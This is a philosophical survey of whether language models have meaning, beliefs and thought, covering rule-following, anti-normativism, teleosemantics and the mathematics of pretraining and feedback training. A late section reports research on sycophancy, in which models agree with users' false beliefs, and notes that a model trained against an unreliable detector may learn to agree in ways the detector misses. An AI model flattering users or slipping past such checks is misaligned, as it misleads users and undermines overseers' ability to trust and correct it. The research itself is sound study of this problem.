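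Gubelmann (2024) responds in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that the octopus could give good advice without any contact with sticks if it had also listened to two islanders who talked only about fighting off bears. Gubelmann argues that anyone who still thinks something is missing must be relying on a theory of meaning, such as the theory that words have meaning because they correspond to objects.

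Gubelmann prefers a theory based on Brandom's. On this theory, "This is a dog" has a meaning, unlike "tkr br drkg", because a community has norms for using it correctly. The norms also determine that "dog" refers to dogs, so no separate link between the word and the animal is necessary. A model can infer these norms from the patterns they leave in what people write, and Gubelmann sees no limit in principle to how well it could use language.

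Gubelmann also denies that the numbers inside a network need grounding, because he sees no reason to treat them as symbols in an inner language. He based this partly on how poorly models performed at systematic reasoning. Models have since become much better at it, so this part of the argument is now weaker. Gubelmann says he would have to reconsider if researchers found good reasons to posit such a language.

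Gubelmann's paper does not argue from feedback training that models take part in norm-governed practices, although *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* credits him with that argument. He discusses feedback training as other philosophers' solution to a grounding problem that he thinks does not arise, and he leaves open whether models understand meaning. In a footnote, he adds that to follow a norm, and not merely act in accordance with it, one must be able to decide not to follow it.

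A few months earlier, Gubelmann (2024) had already argued in a talk, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, that models do not understand meaning. He accepts that community norms give words their meaning. But following Brandom, he holds that a model does not understand this meaning because it acts in accordance with rules without following them and cannot decide to break them, for instance by lying. Whether a model can decide to break a rule is a less clear test than it looks, however. A model playing the werewolf in the party game Werewolf has to tell the other players that it is a villager, and Gubelmann would need to explain why this does not count as deciding to say something false.

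*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* also holds that models cannot lie, and it distinguishes taking part in a practice from being used within one. If Alice asks a model for the capital of France and relies on the answer, she is responsible for the claim, as she would be if she had misread an atlas. The model has learned that people write "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital. This argument challenges anyone who infers from a model's good use of words that it takes part in the practice, but it does not challenge Gubelmann, who also denies that models follow norms.

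The paper goes further and claims that the user's interpretation turns the model's string of words into a claim about the world. Someone who holds the intermediate view should reject this. A traveler who takes "running late" on a departure board to mean "running early" has misread the board and has not given its sentence a new meaning, because the norms of English apply to the reader as well as to the sentence.

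### Bats and borrowed names

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the norms of English cannot determine what a sentence means on a particular occasion without the speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but her listeners can all see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assume she means that. On their interpretation, what she said is true. Yet most people would judge it false, which suggests that her intention matters even when her listeners have good reason to interpret her differently.

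The same problem arises for words that seem to have only one meaning. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English, but in Canadian English it is about footwear. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intentions and beliefs must determine which one is in use. These intentions and beliefs need not be conscious. Sita has the right intention if her concept of the animal, not of the equipment, explains why she said "bat".

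Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even such implicit intentions. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever the word means. That is true of the input, but the layers of a modern language model then adjust each word's representation according to the surrounding words. "Bat" can therefore have one representation in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. If this difference explains what the model writes next, it resembles what they call an implicit intention. They would need a separate argument to deny that either representation is about bats.

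That reply helps people who think models have thoughts more than it helps the intermediate view, which tries to do without intentions. Defenders of the intermediate view can appeal to the conversation instead. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. On their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker meant the animal because they find that interpretation more useful, and the sentence thereby acquires what they call ersatz meaning. This implies, implausibly, that a reader who thought the answer was about sports equipment would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it.

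The conversation will not always settle what a model's sentence means. If a model writes, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," it may be unclear who was wearing the glasses and whose they were. A defender of this view can accept that the second sentence has no definite meaning without concluding the same about every sentence a model produces.

The other possible substitute for intentions is deference to the community. In one example, Lucy first reads about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano on an unreliable website, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano. Some philosophers conclude that she can refer to him simply because she got his name from people who use it for him, and that a model could do the same.

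Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example of Kripke's. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you got the name from people who use it for the emperor, but you are not talking about him. Lucy refers to Peano because reading the website gave her a concept of him, which explains how she uses his name. They argue that a model cannot defer in this way because it cannot acquire such concepts. But the example shows only that a new intention can break a chain of use, so Koch can still hold that a chain continues unless something breaks it.

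Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the comparison with a photocopier. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, but say this is only because the machine preserves the meaning of what she wrote. To show that a model does not preserve meaning, they imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would produce exactly the same outputs, so they conclude that the outputs do not depend on what the words mean. But a photocopier would also make the same marks in both communities, and its copies would still mean different things. If content comes from the community, the two models' identical sentences should differ in meaning too.

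### Relying on experts

People can borrow concepts as well as words. Tyler Burge described a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge concluded that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, even though the patient only partly understood what arthritis is. Experts and other speakers help determine which concept the patient is using.

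If relying on doctors lets the patient have beliefs about arthritis, it is not obvious why a model that relies on the same doctors should have meaningful words but no beliefs. The model may be able to explain arthritis much better than the patient can. A defender of the intermediate view could reply that relying on experts extends a capacity for thought that the patient already has. He has a body that hurts, understands many concepts well, and intends to talk about whatever doctors call arthritis.

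But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can ask why a speaker wouldn't also need to be a thinker already to borrow a word. On Brandom's account, nobody has concepts apart from a shared practice, so the patient differs from the model less than the reply suggests. Someone who accepts that account would have to say what the patient does with the doctor's correction that a model could not.

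## The case that thought does not require shared norms

Burge's patient has a doctor to correct him, and doctors share a standard for using the word "arthritis". Several groups of philosophers think that a person could have thoughts without either. If any of them is right, critics of language models lose one objection to machine thought. That would not show that the models think, and some philosophers who reject the shared-norm condition are sure that the models do not.

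### A lifelong castaway

Simon Blackburn (1984) accepts that words have conditions of correct use, and says no philosopher can seriously deny it. But he does not think a group is better placed than an individual to supply those conditions. In defending the individual, he objects to Kripke that a community has only a finite number of dispositions.

A person can check things alone, without the neighbors that a defender of the community might appeal to. For example, a woman who has lived alone on an island since birth might cut a notch in a stick every morning and notice that there are always 29 or 30 notches from one full moon to the next. One month she reaches the thirtieth notch while the moon is still lopsided. She remembers that she had a fever and cut a notch after every nap, so she scrapes off the extra ones. She seems to have found and corrected her own mistake using only the moon and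 her memory.

Someone who sides with Kripke will say that we are the ones calling this a mistake. Perhaps her rule was one notch for each sleep, in which case the extra notches were correct. *Normativity and Community* defends the general claim behind this reply, that socially isolated individuals cannot produce norms. *How Private Must an Objectionably Private Language Be?* also defends Kripke against Blackburn. It takes Kripke's target to be a language whose only speaker has never been corrected or approved by anyone else. That describes the woman on the island, but not Robinson Crusoe, who grew up among English speakers.

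But a skeptic can make the same reply about a village that keeps a calendar. Everything the villagers have done so far fits more than one rule for cutting notches, and their agreement that some notches are extra is just one more thing they have done. If we say that the village miscounted, we need a reason not to say it about the woman.

One possible reason for the community view, which holds that an individual cannot follow rules on her own, is that she cannot tell whether she is still following her original rule or only thinks she is. But a creature that was usually wrong about its own intentions would hardly count as having any. *The Epistemology of Self knowledge and the Presuppositions of Rule following* argues that one of the most popular arguments for the community view does not account for this point. Kloeg (2013), in *Community Rules*, likewise tries to keep what is right in Wittgenstein's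 remarks on private language without concluding that an individual cannot follow rules.

Blackburn still has to say what makes it true that the woman's rule is one notch a day. According to the encyclopedia article *Rule Following*, his solution is to count more things as facts. Philosophers have proposed many ways of fitting norms into the natural world, and if one of them works, it can be a fact that someone means addition by "plus" even if that fact can't be reduced to a list of dispositions. This is more of a strategy than a finished answer, but it is available whether the rule-follower is an individual or a community.

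If the woman can follow a rule, a lack of standing among speakers, one of Sambrotta's main objections, does not by itself prevent a language model from thinking. Haugeland's objection still stands, because the woman cares whether her count is right. She wants to know when the nights will be bright enough for fishing, and she goes back to the stick when the moon doesn't match it. Anyone who claims that a model has its own standards has to find something in the model that plays the same role as her concern for getting the count right.

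### Rational by nature

A castaway can also reason well or badly, whether or not anyone is there to judge. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) use this kind of standard to argue that ChatGPT does not think. They claim that thinkers are by nature rational, but that ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain that the argument counts a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if the premises entail the conclusion or give it some support. Stoljar and Zhang think that ChatGPT's premises could only be about patterns in English text. If its premise were that "Paris" usually comes after "the capital of France is", and it concluded that Paris is the capital of France, it would be confusing a fact about words with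 a fact about a city. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences could be correct, but it would be thinking only about words.

This part of the argument seems weak, because facts about what people write can confirm facts about the world. If a historian finds a hundred letters that mention the collapse of a bridge, that is a fact about letters, but it is also evidence that the bridge collapsed. The argument also comes close to the redescription fallacy.

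Gottlieb and colleagues argue against the other premise, that thinkers are by nature rational. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining someone who *never* responds correctly to evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that this individual is not a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference, and that anything that makes inferences is thinking. A teacher who marks a step in a pupil's proof as invalid still accepts that the pupil made an inference.

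They argue that this holds on very different theories of inference. On Cameron Buckner's theory, for example, an inference can be a judgment that one situation resembles another. Some lions have learned that they can attack a giraffe safely if it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. If a lioness attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow, she gets kicked in the head, but she has still made an inference.

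But the lioness and the pupil usually get things right, which helps us see what they were trying to do. Stoljar and Zhang ask about a creature with no successes to compare its failures with. It is much less clear that such a creature is making inferences, so Gottlieb and colleagues do not fully answer Stoljar and Zhang. A better reply in defense of language models is that they do not fit this description, since many of the conclusions they write follow from what came before.

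Gottlieb and colleagues do not want to give that reply. They suspect that if models think, they think only by association. If you eat lutefisk and then vomit, the smell of lutefisk may make you feel sick for years, even if you learn that someone had poisoned it. Reasons will not break the connection, but extinction might, where you smell lutefisk repeatedly without getting sick, or counterconditioning, where the smell is paired with something pleasant. They propose that a transition between two mental states is probably associative if only these methods can directly change it.

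They then apply this test to the ways of changing a language model:

- **More pretraining.** A model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". After training on Wikipedia it may write "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as extinction.
- **Feedback training.** If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops writing it. They classify this as counterconditioning.
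- **Changing the settings.** Developers can make a model's choice of words more random. This affects everything the model does, much as an electrode in the brain might, so it is not a direct change to any particular transition.
- **Conversation.** A user can give the model a reason to change its answer. But the weights stay the same during a conversation, and Gottlieb and colleagues think that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights. It therefore cannot come to believe what the user has said, or act on it as a reason.

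Most of the argument depends on the last classification, which assumes a narrow idea of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar argument based on Grace Helton's view that a person doesn't really believe something if they can't change their mind about it. They answer that a model's weights may store lasting representations, while its activity during a conversation forms temporary ones that do respond to evidence. A hotel guest who forgets their room number after checking out still had a belief about it during the stay. If a user tells a model that the museum now closes on Tuesdays, and the model plans the rest of the week around this, its belief could be just as temporary.

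Judging a mental process by how someone changed it can also mislead. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At first the network memorized the examples and did badly on new ones. After thousands more rounds of the same training, it had learned a general method, in effect placing the numbers on a circle and adding there, and it did well on new sums. The training looked like conditioning throughout, but the network learned more than a set of associations.

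### Standards that nobody has to obey

Blackburn, Stoljar and Zhang all think that a thinker has standards to meet. Anti-normativists, including Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and, in her earlier work, Anandi Hattiangadi, doubt even this. They think that calling a belief true describes it, but does not by itself show that anyone ought to have it. On their view, truth sorts beliefs much as an airline's sizing frame sorts bags into those that fit in the cabin and those that do not. No bag ought to be small. A traveler who wants to keep a bag in the cabin has a reason to choose one that fits, but that reason comes from what the traveler wants.

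The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims. The first, which is nearly uncontroversial, is that the meaning of "green" determines what the word is true of. The second is that someone who means green by it is obliged to apply it only to green things. Suppose a villager tells an invading army that a road is clear when she knows it is mined. She has said something false, and perhaps she ought to have said it. It seems odd to add that she neglected a duty that came from the meaning of "clear".

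Daniel Whiting, who defends the normativity of meaning, holds that the duty exists but that other considerations can outweigh it. His view is consistent with the example, but the anti-normativist can explain the example without a duty, so Whiting needs an independent reason to believe in one.

Normativists have a better case about beliefs than about words. You make a mistake if you believe that Lyon is the capital of France, but not if you only imagine that it is. The content is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the kind of state that belief is. Normativists say that a belief ought to be true, and that a state not subject to this standard would not be a belief.

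Anti-normativists can instead explain the difference between believing and imagining by pointing out that beliefs respond to evidence and guide what people do, while imaginings mostly do not. Someone who believes that Lyon is the capital, for example, will send a letter for the French government to the wrong city. Anti-normativists may also argue that the supposed duty at most forbids false beliefs, since it can hardly require us to believe every truth, including the number of blades of grass in every field. Even if normativists are right about belief, their reply gives little support to the claim that thought depends on a community, because a castaway's belief that the water is safe to drink is also the kind of state that ought to be true.

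One compromise holds that the *concept* of meaning is normative but meaning itself is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* attribute it to Allan Gibbard. On such a view, to say what a word means is partly to say how people ought to use it, although the facts that give it this meaning could be entirely ordinary.

Anti-normativism is only a limited objection to the argument for shared norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes norms that hold because a thought has a certain content from norms that give the thought its content. The villager's alleged duty would be a norm of the first kind. But step 3 of the argument concerns the second kind, since it says that a practice of assessment fixes what is correct. Someone could agree that truth creates no duties and still think that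 people's corrections of one another make "green" apply to green things.

Anti-normativists can also argue that norms cannot be the source of all content, because following a rule for "green" requires some idea of what the rule demands, and that idea already has content. This argument is less effective against Sellars, whose learners begin with pattern-governed behavior, which doesn't require an idea of the rule. Anti-normativists therefore also need a positive account of what fixes content.

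An anti-normativist cannot deny that language models have intentional states on the ground that the models recognize no obligations, but may have other objections. Hattiangadi is a leading critic of the view that meaning is normative, yet she and Schoubye deny that what models write means anything, because they think that models lack the necessary intentions.

### Horwich's laws of use

Paul Horwich explains word meaning without appealing to norms. In his view, a word has its meaning because people regularly accept certain sentences containing it in certain circumstances. For instance, people tend to accept "That is red" when looking at a red surface, and this tendency helps explain everything else they do with the word. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, compare these regularities to the ideal gas laws. Real gases depart from those laws, just as speakers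 depart from the regularities when they call brown things red in bad light.

Horwich thinks people ought to use words in the usual way only because they will communicate better if they do. He still gives the community a role, since he holds that the experts' use of a word determines its meaning in the shared language. An individual understands the word if the regularity that explains the experts' use also explains the individual's. This is nearly the opposite of Blackburn's position, which keeps norms and gives up the community. Horwich's ideal laws raise the same worry about circularity as Jared Warren's normal conditions.

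Janović and Babič use the theory to ask whether chatbots follow rules. They distinguish three cases: a speaker who knows a rule and applies it, a speaker who follows a rule without being able to state it, and something that merely behaves as if it followed a rule, as the earth "follows" the law of gravity. Most human speech is of the second kind. For Horwich, following a rule in this way requires that an ideal law govern the speaker's behavior. Janović and Babič think a language model seems to meet this requirement, since training could build the law into it.

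Janović and Babič hesitate because Horwich considered a further requirement, that a speaker be able to act against a first inclination and correct itself. They say that a language model can revise its output only when someone prompts it to, and that it has no senses and no means of acting. But many current models check and revise their own work before answering, and some use images and tools, so these reasons are now much weaker. Horwich was also not sure that self-correction was necessary. Even so, Janović and Babič do not take the success of chatbots as an argument for his theory or against its rivals.

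It is harder to say what it would be for a model to *accept* a sentence. Horwich says that a person accepts a sentence if they reason and behave as though it were true. A model writing dialogue for a flat-earther will produce "The earth is flat" without accepting it in this sense. To apply Horwich's theory, we therefore have to distinguish the sentences a model accepts from those it merely produces, which is close to asking what it believes.

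### What a state is for

Another way to explain mistakes without norms is to appeal to functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so a heart that stops has failed to perform its function, although it has broken no rule. Ruth Millikan applies this idea to representations, whose functions depend on what helped earlier ones survive and spread. Fred Dretske argues that learning can also give states functions. Suppose a bird eats a certain kind of butterfly, gets sick, and then avoids anything that looks like it. A state in the bird's brain now has the function of indicating that kind of butterfly. When the bird avoids a harmless lookalike, that state has misrepresented it.

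Millikan also has an answer to Kripke's skeptic. Male hoverflies chase passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. Past males faced only a finite number of cases, so their turns fit many rules, including strange ones that differ from the normal rule only in cases that have never come up. But Millikan argues that only the normal rule explains why turning this way led to offspring. If she is right, the flies' history determines what counts as a wrong turn, without other flies having to criticize it.

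The skeptic might say that a strange rule explains the successes as well as the normal one does, because the two agree in every case that occurred. Millikan has to reply that an explanation should not include exceptions that made no difference. That seems reasonable in biology, but it brings back something like David Lewis's appeal to naturalness.

Goldstein and Levinstein think language models can have functions of this kind. Training keeps the weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps the traits that help organisms reproduce. Mutations are random, while a training program adjusts the weights in a direction that reduces the error. But Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this difference matters, because both processes give a system a function that it can perform normally or abnormally.

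It is less certain what states with these functions represent. Because frogs eat flies, Millikan can say that a state in the frog's brain represents food. Karen Neander thinks that the similar state in a toad represents small, dark, moving things. On her account, a toad that snaps at a small dark pellet has represented it correctly, even though it is not food. Similarly, a state that helps a language model write "Paris" might represent the city or only the pattern of words.

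Goldstein and Levinstein favor the view that the model represents the city itself, because representing the world can be a good way to predict text. They cite an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark on Llama 2, a model that had learned only from text. Gurnee and Tegmark could estimate from the model's internal activity where places were and when events had happened. The results were similar for different kinds of things, such as cities and landmarks, and changed little with the wording of the prompt.

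The experiment shows that the model's states carry information about places, but not that carrying it is their *function*. For that, the states must also have survived training because they carried the information. Researchers can test part of this by altering those states, as others did with Othello-GPT. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that feedback on whether answers are true might strengthen the case. But even if a state definitely had the function of representing Paris, the model would have only a representation, and the toad has representations too. To have beliefs, a model must also use its representations in something like the way people use theirs.

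### The best explanation of what a system does

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett would say that even a chess program has beliefs and desires, because we can predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's view that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. So a system cannot have a belief without any desires for the belief to serve.

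van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply this way of thinking to chatbots. They point out that we never observe other people's beliefs either, and that we attribute them because doing so helps us to predict what people will do without studying their brains. They would replace the question of whether models *really* understand with the question of when it makes sense to treat them as understanding. Someone who wants to know whether a particular attribution is true will find this unsatisfying, since it can be useful to say that a car does not want to start.

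Several sets of beliefs and desires may also explain the same behavior. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that if a person wrote what a language model writes, we would assume the person wanted to be cooperative and believed these words would achieve that. But a model that told a user that Paris was the capital of France might want to help the user, please the user, or just continue the text plausibly. To tell which, we would have to see what the model did when these desires conflicted, for instance when the user wanted to hear that the capital was Lyon.

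Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model that can only produce text could still have desires, because a person who did nothing but write messages could still have beliefs and desires. They mention experiments in which models played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. One model made more generous offers after it had played the player who accepts or rejects. They find better evidence in coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes that the fault is in a particular file.

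Goldstein and Levinstein also see reasons for caution. An agent's goals come from a user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. The first point is not very troubling, since employees also pursue goals that others give them. Goldstein and Levinstein are more worried that slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to explain its behavior by any one set of goals. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the different behavior. They conclude that models represent the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

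Interpretationism still relies on some norms. To predict the chess program, we have to assume that it will usually do what it *ought* to do, given its goal. Donald Davidson likewise thought that we can interpret someone only if we treat them as largely rational. This standard of rationality does not require the system to belong to a community, but it gives Stoljar and Zhang some support, because nobody could interpret a system that never reasoned correctly.

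### Starting from the observation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are more confident. They begin with what anyone can observe. When you ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, they say, it understands your question and answers it. They then argue that such abilities come as part of a network, so a system that has them also has beliefs, desires and the rest of a mind. They do not apply a theory of content to language models, and they say they are not functionalists, meaning that they do not define mental states by what those states do.

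Much of the book is about bad reasons for resisting this conclusion. One is the redescription fallacy, such as calling a language model "just autocomplete". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but that doesn't mean he is *just* a basketball player. Another is treating strange errors as proof that a system has no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody infers that they have no thoughts. Stoljar and Zhang's argument is less vulnerable to this second criticism than most, because it concerns a system that never reasons well, but it would not apply to a system that reasons well only some of the time.

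A critic will object that "it understands your question" describes what is in dispute, and that we observe only a suitable answer. Cappelen and Dever make a similar complaint about skeptics who claim that text prediction explains everything a model does. If "everything" includes understanding, these skeptics have admitted that the model understands. If "everything" excludes understanding, they have assumed what they set out to prove.

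We can hear that a pupil has understood a question without consulting a theory, but we also know a good deal about how pupils come to give answers. We would take back our judgment if we found that this one was reading the answers from a card. Ned Block's hypothetical machine, which looks up all its replies, would sound just as if it understood. To trust the same judgment about a language model, we need some evidence that it does not work that way, and we would need this evidence even without the claim that thought depends on shared norms.

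## Whether feedback teaches norms or only regularities

A pupil who reads the answers from a card and a pupil who has learned the subject differ in how they came to give their answers. A language model comes to give its answers through training, and every kind of training needs a way to tell better outputs from worse ones. So for each kind we can ask what makes an output better, and whether a system that improved by that measure would have learned a norm or only a regularity.

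### Prediction and the popular error

Suppose that the question of how long a goldfish can remember things comes up 100 times in the training text. Sixty writers answer "three seconds", which is the popular error, and 40 answer "weeks", which is true. Ignore all other answers, and let *p* be the probability that the model gives to "three seconds". Pretraining then tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

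loss = −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when *p* is 0.6, so the model does best if it gives the error a probability of 0.6 and the truth 0.4. A model that gave the truth a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 1.42, and training would adjust its weights to make the truth less likely.

Training on sample conversations uses the same kind of formula. Fan (2026) explains in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that this training brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to those of whoever wrote the samples. If the writers know about goldfish, the model will learn to say "weeks", but only because they wrote it.

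In real text, the best prediction also depends on the surrounding words. "Weeks" is more likely in an aquarium manual than on a joke website, so a model that predicts well has to learn which kinds of writers tend to get things right. But its best prediction on the joke website is still "three seconds".

*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a model with only pretraining has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. It argues that a belief is defective if it is false, but a state of such a model is defective only if it makes the model's predictions worse. A simple but false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better than an accurate one. The paper also argues that there is no reason to demand consistency from a system whose task is to reproduce text from the internet, because that text contradicts itself.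 Such a model, like a toaster, cannot be irrational because no standard of rationality applies to it.

They suggest that things may be different if someone selected the training text *because* it is true. But if two developers trained identical models on the same encyclopedia, one choosing it for its accuracy and the other for its low price, then only the first model could have beliefs, even though both would have the same weights. Philosophers who explain content by function can accept such a difference because they think a state's history matters. Still, a developer's reason for buying an encyclopedia seems a weak basis for a function, because neither model ever changed as a result of saying something false.

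### The arithmetic of feedback

In feedback training, a model can change because it said something false. Developers want answers that earn a high reward, but they also want the model to go on writing fluent text, so they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For a given question, the program tries to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(new, original)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. To calculate it, take ln(new probability / original probability) for each answer, and average the results using the new probabilities. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty also keeps the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model was trained to score.

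Fan derives the probabilities that maximize this quantity. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and the results are then rescaled so that they add up to 1:

new probability = original probability × exp(reward/β) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of the products for all the answers. In the goldfish example, suppose β is 0.5, the true answer gets a reward of 1, and the false answer gets 0. Multiplying the true answer's probability of 0.4 by exp(2), or about 7.39, gives 2.96. Multiplying the false answer's 0.6 by exp(0), which is 1, leaves it at 0.6. Dividing by the total of 3.56 gives the true answer a new probability of 0.83. If raters reward the false answer instead, the same steps raise its probability to 0.92.

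| Answer | Original model | After rewarding the truth | After rewarding the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three seconds" | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| "Weeks" | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

The penalty keeps the model's probability of telling the truth at 0.83, where the average reward minus the penalty is 0.63. If the model told the truth every time, the average reward would rise to 1, but the penalty would rise to 0.46, leaving 0.54. With a β of 0.25, the penalty for drifting is smaller, and the probability of telling the truth reaches 0.97.

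The formula multiplies the original model's probabilities, so the effect of feedback also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If the original model gave the true answer once in a thousand times, a reward of 1 with β at 0.5 would still leave that answer's probability below one percent.

A real program cannot list every possible answer, so it samples some, scores them and adjusts the weights a little at a time. The formula therefore describes an ideal result. Fan notes that the objective is the same whether the reward comes from people's preferences or from an automatic check.

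The calculation does not depend on which answer is true, so feedback does not teach a norm of truth just by being feedback. But a model can learn something other than what people usually write, since in this example the true answer starts in the minority and ends up far ahead.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Rewards often come from people who compare pairs of answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer the wrong answer, "three seconds", to "weeks". The reward model fits their choices best if it scores the wrong answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With β at 0.5, that difference raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.77, so the language model gives it more often than the raters chose it.

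In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this kind of mathematics to explain why models flatter their users. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has signaled, for example by writing "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each such prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

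They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the scores favored agreement and reduced it on prompts where the scores favored correction. The model was also more sycophantic after feedback training than before it.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might reward agreement with a user's mistake. Raters may like an answer that sounds supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second explanation is right, the problem should be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

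The bias they describe favors whatever the user believes. If one user thinks goldfish forget everything in three seconds and another thinks they remember for weeks, a fully sycophantic model will tell each user that they are right. A reward for agreeing with the user cannot supply the standard that the shared-norm condition requires, because it makes opposite answers right for different people. On most of the prompts, however, the scores favored the correction, so the same feedback also rewarded something closer to truth.

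Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. But applying the penalty requires detecting the agreement, which can be implicit, as when a model mentions only the evidence for a belief. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

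### From a score to the world

Some philosophers think feedback can connect a model's internal states with the world if raters do reward true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set two conditions for a state to represent something. It must carry information about that thing, and it must have been selected because it carries that information. They think training on human writing meets the first condition, since people write as they do partly because of how the world is.

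Their clearest argument for the second condition appeals to feedback on factual accuracy. Suppose a state in the network carries the information that goldfish remember things for weeks, and this helps the model give answers that raters reward as true. Training then keeps the state because it carries that information. If so, the state has the function of tracking a fact about goldfish, and it can fail to perform that function. They argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in a narrow domain such as a board game, where keeping track of the pieces helps a model predict the next move.

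Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a system with such states has a mind or understands language. They also allow that a model's states may track features of the world that match no human concept. This matters for the shared-norm condition because a state that represents something other than what we mean by "memory" would not have to meet our standard for using the word.

Raters, however, reward what they *believe* to be true, so if they share the popular error, feedback will select states that track the error. Hofweber and colleagues, who also think that feedback can give a model's states the aim of truth, concede that the connection between approval and truth may be too weak for this. They compare the problem with the old question of whether perception tells us about the world or only about how things appear. The comparison helps Coelho Mollo and Millière, because a frog snaps at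 whatever looks like a fly, and yet a state in its brain can have the function of tracking food, since snapping at such things usually fed its ancestors. Similarly, if raters look things up before they score an answer, their approval may be a good enough guide to the truth to give a model's states the function of tracking it.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks this overlooks a difference between frogs and language models. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so it suffers when its own representations of flies are wrong. In feedback training, the raters have contact with the world, while the model receives only a number that reflects their judgment of a piece of text. He argues that the model borrows its connection with the world from the raters.

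He imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a language model from Earth. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a deadly vacuum. The model will keep generating suggestions to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

This is a good objection to a model that learns only from old text. It is weaker against a model that can read the settlers' air pressure gauge, or against the robots that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, whose training depends on whether their actions succeed. The example also shows that the model's information is out of date, but this doesn't show that the information is about nothing, since a settler who had slept through the journey might make the same mistake and suggest a walk outside.

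Cojocariu's point that the connection is borrowed counts against people who want to explain content without a community, but it is much less of a problem for those who accept the shared-norm condition, since on that view every learner gets the standard from other people. Cojocariu says that a burn teaches a child the word "hot". But no such experience teaches a child that Tuesday comes after Monday, so another person has to correct the child who gets it wrong.

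### Correcting a child

People often repair misunderstandings, and not only with small children. Schlangen cites the study in which about half of infants' attempts to communicate led to repair, and also a study of several languages in which someone tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. When people talked while working on a task together, between 4 and 5.8 percent of turns contained a request for clarification.

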